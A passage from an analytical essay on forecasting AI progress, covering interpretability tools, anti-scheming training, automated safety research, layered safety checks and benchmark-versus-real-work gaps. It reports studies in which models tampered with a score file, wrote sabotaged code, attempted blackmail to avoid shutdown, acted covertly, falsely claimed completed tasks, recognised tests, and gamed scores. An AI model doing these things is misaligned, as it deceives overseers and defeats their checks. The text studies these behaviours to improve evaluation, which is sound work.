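The comparison was a little unfair to the autoencoders, because they had already helped improve the probe's training data. They revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, and the researchers removed this and similar differences before training the probe, which might otherwise have learned to look for question marks. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports similar results in finding such flaws with simpler methods.

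One task is weak evidence against a whole method, and harmful intent may be a loose mixture of many concepts that no autoencoder would learn as a single feature. Smith and colleagues took this into account. They gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority because several other groups had also found disappointing results, but they still recommended the method for investigating strange behaviour. Autoencoders had performed worse than they expected, and probes had performed better.

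Sparse autoencoders are usually judged by how well they reproduce activations, which may have encouraged the high expectations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, so judging them by reproduction alone would have greatly overstated how well they worked.

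#### Nanda's case for several tools

Neel Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team behind these results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it had moved away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards problems where it can measure progress on a concrete task. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the change with an example from Anthropic. Researchers there were studying whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was in a test, and directly adjusting the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

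In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda described himself as a convert to probes, which he called simple, boring and effective. He argued for using several methods, each adding some confidence that a system is safe.

One reason to combine several safety techniques is that it is hard to prove a model has no plan to deceive. Finding such a plan inside the model is good evidence of a problem, but when a tool finds nothing, the model may be honest or the tool may have missed the plan. Behavioural tests can also mislead, because a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test. Even an inaccurate tool can be worth using if it catches problems that the others miss.

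By this argument, interpretability is valuable even if it doesn't reach Amodei's goal. But the argument also lowers the standard of proof, since almost any tool adds something to a portfolio. Nanda's insistence on measurable tasks is a sensible safeguard, because without it researchers could keep defending a method that never beats a simple alternative.

#### What the 2026 work added

In July 2026, a new method from Anthropic gave more reason for optimism. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state into a list of words. The researchers measured how small changes in the activations at one stage of processing affect what the model later writes, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. For each word in the model's vocabulary, this gives a pattern that makes the model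 more likely to use that word later. The lens ranks words by how strongly their patterns appear in the internal state, whether or not the model ever writes them.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on cases from Anthropic's audits of its models. In one, someone had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, but the model edited the file containing the score instead. As it typed the false values, the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens. They also examined a model trained to write sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick".

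Another test placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged blackmail scenario. An AI assistant with access to company email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the patterns associated with being tested. The share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%) and still refused on ethical grounds in most of the others.

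Without the second experiment, a tester would have been overconfident. Zero cases in 180 independent runs would normally put the true rate below about 2%, but that range allows only for chance, not for the possibility that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The 7% isn't an estimate of real-world behaviour either, since removing the patterns may have had other effects and all the runs came from six prompts.

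Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the lens as an imperfect tool that can identify only concepts with a single-token name. The patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all harmful reasoning passes through these patterns, and a sufficiently practised behaviour might bypass them. Nanda has independently replicated some of the findings on another model.

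These results make the 2027 goal look more reachable than it did after sparse autoencoders disappointed. Anyone who judged all of interpretability by that method's failure was too pessimistic. But a handful of striking cases shows only that the lens can catch some problems. Amodei's goal was to catch most of them, and these cases don't show what share the lens would catch.

### Training a model not to deceive

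Developers can also try to train bad behaviour out of a model. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training against scheming, which means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. They measured covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

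The researchers worried that punishing a model for scheming might only teach it to hide the behaviour better. They therefore used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to read a set of written principles and reason about them before acting. The principles ban covert actions and require the model to report violations. OpenAI hoped the model would apply them in situations it had never seen.

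To test this, other researchers built more than 180 environments that differed from the training tasks. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. Some rare but serious failures remained.

The improvement was much smaller on conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, including some where a model might claim to have finished a task when it hadn't. Training reduced deception there from 31.4% to 14.2%, or by a factor of 2.2. OpenAI warns that the two results aren't directly comparable because they were measured differently, and it doesn't fully understand why the second improvement was smaller.

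#### Why awareness of being tested clouds the gain

A possible reason is that the trained models had become better at recognising tests. OpenAI checked whether this mattered by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when researchers removed the thought that the situation was a test, and rarer when they added it. Awareness of being tested also rose after the anti-scheming training.

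A small calculation shows how much this could distort the result. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test. Then

measured rate = (1 − a) × r

where a is the share of tests that the model recognises and r is its rate of covert action when it thinks the situation is real.

| | Tests recognised (a) | Rate when the model thinks it is real (r) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35% | 20% | 13% |
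| After training, with some real improvement | 90% | 4% | 0.4% |
| After training, with no real improvement | 98% | 20% | 0.4% |

The values of a and r are invented, but both versions of the trained model match the published rates for o3, so we can't tell from the measured rate alone which version is right. In one, a fivefold improvement looks like an improvement of more than thirtyfold. In the other, the model is just as deceptive as before and has only become better at spotting tests.

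At least part of the gain was probably real. Deception also fell by more than half in the realistic conversations, and the trained models referred to the written principles in their reasoning on new tasks. But the thirtyfold figure seems a poor forecast of how much the training would help in ordinary use.

More testing of the same kind may not resolve this, because OpenAI found that ordinary reinforcement learning also makes models more aware of tests. The study relied on reading the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI's chief scientist expects today's main auditing methods to become less reliable as models improve.

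### From superalignment to automated safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people within four years. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and use it to do much of the remaining work. OpenAI acknowledged that success wasn't guaranteed.

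Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after forming it. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products.

The plan was far too optimistic about what the team would achieve, but it failed at the first step of a single-lever forecast, which is estimating how far people will push the lever. Ten months of work with too little computing power is poor evidence about whether four years of full effort would have succeeded. Sceptics would also have been wrong to take the end of the team as proof that AI systems couldn't do useful safety research.

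In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a narrow version of the idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in other models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), made-up claims, social bias and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the result with the other agents before trying again. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. They could see which benchmarks counted towards their score, but not the test questions.

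The score is the share of possible improvement that a method achieves. On each benchmark this is

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

so a rise from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, where an ordinary average would give it 33%. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

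The agents succeeded on all ten failures, and for each one the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of a separate set of simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 noisy results. The comparison doesn't establish that agents are better researchers, but it supports the claim that they can try many promising ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues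 paid the researchers.

The full system reduced sycophancy but didn't eliminate it, closing 23% and 29% of the gap in two comparisons. The main target models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, though separate week-long runs reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion.

The experiment closest to real use involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual safety training. A slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had around 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on a combined behavioural test, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that test, which covered only the ten chosen failures.

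Chen and colleagues found two reasons not to rely on a single target. When the agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to others. Reducing one failure can also make another worse, so the experiment on Opus 4.8 had to address all ten failures at once.

Chen and colleagues also checked all 1,601 attempts for cheating and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score. None of the 39 became a reported result. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a system that tried harder might be more difficult to catch.

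The experiment is a real success for automated safety research, and it came almost a year before OpenAI's four-year timeline, set in 2023, would have ended in July 2027. But all ten failures already had public tests, so the agents could see whether they were improving. The Superalignment team set out to control systems whose work people can't easily judge, and that problem has no comparable score. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally receive.

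### How much protection several techniques give

No single technique in this record is reliable enough to use alone, so developers combine them. The combination protects less if the techniques fail in the same cases.

Suppose a developer has three techniques that each miss 10% of harmful cases. Every technique checks every case, and any one of them can stop it. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

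0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that some shared cause defeats all three techniques in 5% of cases. Each still misses 10% overall, so in the other 95% of cases each must miss about 5.3%, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. If the failures in those remaining cases are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

Each technique performs the same as before when tested separately, but 50 times as many harmful cases get through, almost all of them from the shared cause. The table adds a fourth technique to the example.

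| Techniques | Harmful cases missed per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One | 1,000 |
| Three with independent failures | 10 |
| Three with a shared cause of failure | 501 |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same weakness that also misses 10% | 500 |
| The same three, plus a fourth without that weakness that misses 50% | 251 |
| The same three, plus a fourth without that weakness that misses 10% | 50 |

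Adding a fourth technique with the same weakness prevents about one more miss in 10,000 cases, while adding one that misses half of all cases, but for unrelated reasons, prevents 250. This is the best argument for Nanda's portfolio, and it means developers should choose techniques partly for how differently they fail.

How checks are arranged also matters. A developer might save money and reduce false alarms by running a cheap probe on every conversation and sending only the suspicious ones to a more expensive check. Both checks then have to catch a harmful case. If each catches 90% of harmful cases and their failures are independent, together they catch 81% and miss 19%, which is worse than either alone. Multiplying the two miss rates would wrongly give a forecast of 1%.

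Developers can look for shared weaknesses by running all their techniques on the same cases and counting the cases that more than one misses. In 1,000 harmful cases, two of the techniques in the example would both miss about 10 if their failures were independent and about 53 with the shared cause, a difference that is easy to detect.

The count will be too low, though, if the shared cause is rare or absent in the test cases. Awareness of being tested is an especially troublesome cause because it could make a model look safe in behavioural tests, audits and measurements of its safety training at once. The joint failures would then appear only when the model treated its actions as real.

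## Why gains on tests become smaller gains in real work

AI systems can do better on tests than in ordinary work for reasons other than awareness of being tested. In the software firm example, the forecaster converted a test score of 52% into a 26% share of real bugs, but forecasters seldom have good evidence for such a conversion. Gains in real work have mostly been smaller than gains on tests, though some forecasters who allowed for this underestimated the real gains.

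### What tests leave out

A typical test task has a clear goal, comes with all the necessary information and has an answer that a program can score. Work is often different. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

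Radiology is one example. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025, US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. Yet Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine Works in Progress that American programmes were offering a record 1,208 training places and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, about 48% more than in 2015.

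Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as overseeing scans and talking to patients and other doctors. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

His forecast combined the claim that AI will get much better quickly with the claim that it will transform the world. Hanania, a political commentator, advises keeping the two apart. Hanania thinks people who made the first claim have clearly been right, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. In radiology, part of the explanation is that the job has always involved more than reading images.

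Software tests have similar gaps. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists several that METR itself acknowledged in its time-horizon tasks: a program scores every task, no task involves other AI agents, and few tasks limit resources or penalize mistakes. A system that can't do this simplified version of a job is unlikely to manage the real one, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. But success on the simplified version is much weaker evidence that a system can do the job.

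METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. In one task, AI systems had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. AI systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

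But AI systems are improving at these tasks too. METR rated the test designs of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The trend is hard to measure because people have to do the scoring. Reinforcement learning is also harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, so AI systems may improve more slowly at such tasks than at ones that are easy to check.

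### A trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025 to measure how much AI tools helped programmers with their own work. The 16 programmers had an average of about five years' experience on the large open-source projects in the trial. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

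The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. On a task that takes two hours without AI, they would have expected to finish in about 91 minutes and needed about 143. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%. After finishing the work, the programmers still believed AI had cut their working time by 20%.

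The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so AI probably did slow these programmers down, but by an uncertain amount. Their mistaken impression afterwards matters for forecasting because evidence about AI at work often comes from surveys of how much time people think they save.

Becker and colleagues suggest several causes. The programmers already knew their projects well, so AI had less to add. The projects were large and had unwritten standards that an AI system couldn't easily learn. Programmers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading the ones they rejected.

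A smaller METR study from the same year shows how automatic scoring can hide such problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but METR judged that none of the code it reviewed was ready to use without changes. Typical problems included missing documentation and too few new tests.

The trial covered only 16 programmers, all experts in code they had worked on for years, and more than half had never used Cursor before. Someone new to a project might have gained a lot from the same tools. The tools also improved quickly, so a forecaster who treated the 19% slowdown as permanent would have underestimated AI, while the programmers had overestimated it.

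METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported the first results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

METR considered these estimates unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they supplied. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most.

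Suppose all of a programmer's tasks take equally long without AI, and AI saves 60% of the time on half of them and 10% on the other half. The true average saving is 35%. If the programmer keeps half of the high-saving tasks out of the trial, the measured average falls to about 27%, and if they keep all of them out, it falls to 10%. METR therefore thought the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate, and began changing the design of the experiment.

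### What AI companies measure on their own tasks

AI companies have begun to publish how often their systems complete tasks that employees give them at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, gives success rates for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for those estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those estimated to take four to eight hours.

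Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table shows OpenAI's three main examples and two rates from the same report, taken from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
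| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

A forecaster would think agents were close to taking over this work or far from it, depending on whether they saw only the first row or only the last. Across broader categories, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks to build research infrastructure between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

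OpenAI warns that the success rates also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and researchers assign equal numbers of each. The overall rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to 70% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 63%, even though the agents haven't improved at either kind of task.

A change in the mix of tasks can also hide progress. OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* describes researchers increasingly giving agents longer and higher-level tasks. If researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work, the success rate can stay flat while the agents improve.

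Test results also depend on what counts as success. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge outcomes and left out cases where the result was uncertain. This probably removed some of the tasks whose quality is hardest to assess. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks judged successful had needed at least one human intervention. As TechRadar notes, work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

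### How far time horizons overstate real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam, a technology writer, compares these company figures with forecasts based on time horizons. He estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Google published similar data for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam gets the corresponding forecast from a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index goes with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The resulting horizons are roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, which is 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario overshoots results on real tasks by a factor of more than 100, although the AI 2027 team later found that events overall had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

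The 33-fold gap depends partly on the conversion from the index. Naam's chart of METR's own measurements ends with an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI's October agents used newer models, so a like-for-like gap would probably be larger than 15-fold. How much larger depends on whether the rule of thumb still holds beyond the range METR can measure.

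#### Different meanings of task length

Part of the gap comes from how people estimate task length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR defines task length as the time needed by someone who knows the field but has no background on the particular task. A company's own researcher already knows the code and the project, and might finish the same task much sooner.

In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the professionals it timed. It adds that different conventions for timing people could change a time horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times faster than METR's reference person. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about 3-fold for OpenAI and from 41-fold to about 4-fold for Google.

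Ten is the upper end of that range, so the remaining gap is probably larger. Even so, the definition could account for more of the 33-fold difference than all other factors combined. A "four-hour task" may involve very different amounts of work in METR's data and in OpenAI's.

#### Tasks that nobody could complete

Naam's figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI already includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. He raised the success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for failures in the agents' tools, so the figure is higher than OpenAI's unadjusted data imply.

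Such an adjustment can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible regardless of their length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent then has to complete 94% of the possible ones. On METR's curve, with the earlier illustrative slope of 0.7, this divides the 80% horizon by about four but the 50% horizon by only 1.4. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, the agent could not reach 80% at any task length.

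An employer may care about the lower number, because failures waste time whatever their cause. But a forecaster who wants to know how capable the agents are shouldn't count requests that no person could have completed.

#### Does fast growth close the gap?

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, and Naam points out that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven. If the length of real tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, AI will reach today's forecast level on real work in about 20 months. If it doubles every eight months, that will take about 40 months, and the forecast will have moved much further ahead by then.

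Naam argues that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on tests. By his account, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks increased far less between June and October than the forecasts implied. But between March and October, OpenAI's agents more than doubled the share of long tasks they completed.

Both observations can be true. As a rough check, we can treat the two-to-four-hour tasks as taking 2.8 hours and the four-to-eight-hour tasks as taking 5.7 hours, then draw METR's curve through the two success rates for each month.

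| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the four months in METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon barely changes. Agents became much better at long tasks, but the curve of success rate against task length also became flatter. Each curve has only two points, so these figures can't settle the dispute. The 80% values are especially uncertain because they lie far below the range of the data, and their match with Naam's adjusted 16 minutes is partly luck.

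The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate should depend on how the agent will be used. An agent that succeeds half the time can be very helpful if a person can quickly check its work. If checking takes as long as doing the task, even 80% may be too low.

A forecaster can underestimate a test result and still overestimate how much it will matter in practice. Forecasts of the time horizon, for example, have sometimes been too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra expected the best 50% horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed about 15. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours weeks later, although the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts were much too conservative.

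### Why one faster step doesn't make the whole job faster

Even if AI performs as well in real work as on a test, the gain may cover only part of a job. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967, and the formula named after him applies to any job whose steps are all necessary.

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and AI makes a fraction f of it s times faster. The other part still takes 1 − f. The faster part now takes f/s, so the new total is (1 − f) + f/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

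speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI speeds up 60% of the work tenfold, the whole job takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, so it becomes about 2.2 times faster. The table shows how the result changes with f and s. Its first row uses the 36% of their time that radiologists spent interpreting images.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
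|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

A radiologist with a perfect, instant image reader could do at most 1.6 times as much work. That is still a large gain, and if doctors ordered more scans as a result, hospitals might need just as many radiologists as before.

Once AI has made 60% of a job ten times faster, the other 40% takes up 87% of the job's new total time. Speeding up the first part further then saves little more time. OpenAI expects the same in its research, where the tasks hardest to automate will take a growing share of people's effort and become the main bottlenecks.

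But forecasts based on Amdahl's law can also be too low, because AI may spread to more of the work. If AI makes the affected tasks ten times faster, raising their share of the work from 60% to 90% increases the overall speed-up from 2.2 times to 5.3 times. A forecaster who holds the share fixed makes the mistake that Erdil found in Acemoglu's forecast.

The basic formula also leaves out work that AI creates. If r is the extra time for writing instructions, waiting and checking, as a fraction of the original time, the formula becomes

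speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s + r)

Suppose AI makes 30% of a programming task twice as fast. That alone would cut the total time by 15%. But if writing instructions for the AI and checking its output add 34% of the original time, the task takes 19% longer, the same slowdown as in METR's trial. These inputs are invented, but they show how a tool can speed up coding and still make the whole task slower.

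#### From coding to releases, and from employees to companies

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that gains similarly shrank between stages of software production. AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't increase to match.

If all the extra activity represented faster work, coding would be 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent. By Amdahl's formula, this implies that coding makes up about 36% of the work behind a release. That share is only rough, because 180% is the highest estimate of the increase in activity and programmers may make more changes per release. A forecast of releases based on coding activity alone would still have been far too high.

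Individual workers can also gain much more than their company. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. When METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026, it estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) reports both figures.

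METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A 12-fold gain on about half of the work, taken at face value, would make the work 1.9 times as fast overall. This matches METR's figure but doesn't show that Anthropic has automated half its research, because METR's figure measures how fast test scores improve, not how long a fixed job takes.

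### When one input can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that every step remains necessary, but researchers can sometimes work around a shortage. A team with plenty of researchers but few chips might think longer about which experiments to run, or test its ideas on smaller models. A forecast of how much AI will speed up AI research therefore depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra compute.

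Economists often describe this with a formula called a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is research output.
- L is research labour, including work by AI agents.
- K is the compute available for experiments.
- a sets how much weight labour has.
- ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions when σ is close to 0, and can replace each other fairly well when it is above 1. At σ = 0.5, the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but output approaches L^a × K^(1 − a) as σ approaches 1.

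Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. AI agents then multiply research labour while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

With 10 times the labour, elasticities of substitution of 0.5 and 2 give outputs that differ by a factor of about 2.4. With 100 times the labour, the factor is 15. The effects of modest automation therefore give forecasters only limited evidence about the effects of much more automation.

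The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their first model gave a value of about 2.6, which would make compute a weak limit on automated research, but their second gave about zero, which would make it a hard limit.

The second model accounts for the growth of the best AI systems. If researchers have to test ideas on systems close to full size, each experiment takes more compute as those systems grow. A company might have ten times the compute and still run no more relevant experiments than before. If researchers can use small systems to find out which ideas will work on large ones, the first model's estimate is more relevant. Whitfill and Wu's data, from four companies over about a decade, can't show which model is right.

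OpenAI's experience in 2026 is some evidence that compute is scarce. In August the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power assigned to them fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reports that researchers moved other work onto the chips, making up for about 85% of the drop. They evidently had other work ready to run, although some of it may have been less valuable.

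In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation, the typical respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute to keep coding agents for three months. The lower figure for compute suggests that agents replace staff more easily than they replace compute. But the questions were hypothetical, and a team might find it easier to do without some staff for three months than for three years.

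Agents have also added a great deal of labour without an equally large change in measured progress. According to iXBT, agent work per OpenAI researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two versions use different tests, and research done by agents in October may not affect a finished model until months later. It is therefore too early to conclude that the added labour had little effect.

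Forecasters who expected bottlenecks to keep the effect small have also been wrong. METR estimated that improvement at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold, which surprised some of METR's staff. METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold that year.

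According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously slow Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the review. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so the public can't check METR's reasoning. METR warns that the 1.9-fold figure may overstate the real improvement in Anthropic's models, because it comes from tasks that are easy to verify.

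## Why estimates of one method's effect run too high

Forecasters usually estimate how much a new training method will help by starting from the gain its inventors reported. That gain is often too large, even if everyone involved was honest. Several groups have retested AI methods under equal conditions and found that most of the gains shrank, some vanished, and a few held up, though at least one of the retests may have been too harsh.

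### Picking the winner

Suppose researchers try 20 training methods that have no effect. They test each method once on a benchmark where measured gains vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. About half the methods will seem to help, and the researchers publish the best one. On average, its measured gain will be about 9 points, all of it due to chance.

When a team tries 20 versions of an idea and reports the best result, that result tends to be too high. Each of the 20 measurements is as likely to be too low as too high, but a version with a lucky measurement is more likely to be picked. The same bias arises when 20 teams try one version each and only the luckiest publishes.

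*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decisions in general. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. The table shows the average overstatement when all the options have the same true value. The rows for 20 and 100 options extend the paper's calculation.

| Options tried | Overstatement, in standard deviations | With noise of 5 points |
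|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 points |

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that when estimates are unbiased, the winner's estimate can't be too low on average. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than that option's true value. The winner's error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

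The overstatement is smaller when the methods' true gains differ, because the best method then has the highest estimate more often. Suppose three methods have true gains of −5, 0 and 5 points, with the same 5 points of noise. The best method has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the highest estimate is still 2.7 points too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original figures, which implied an overstatement of only 1.1 points, after a reader led them to an error in their simulation.

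Testing the winner again on new data removes this bias. In the first example, the average gain on the second test would be zero. Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution with their automated safety researchers by checking each winning method on a benchmark the agents didn't know about.

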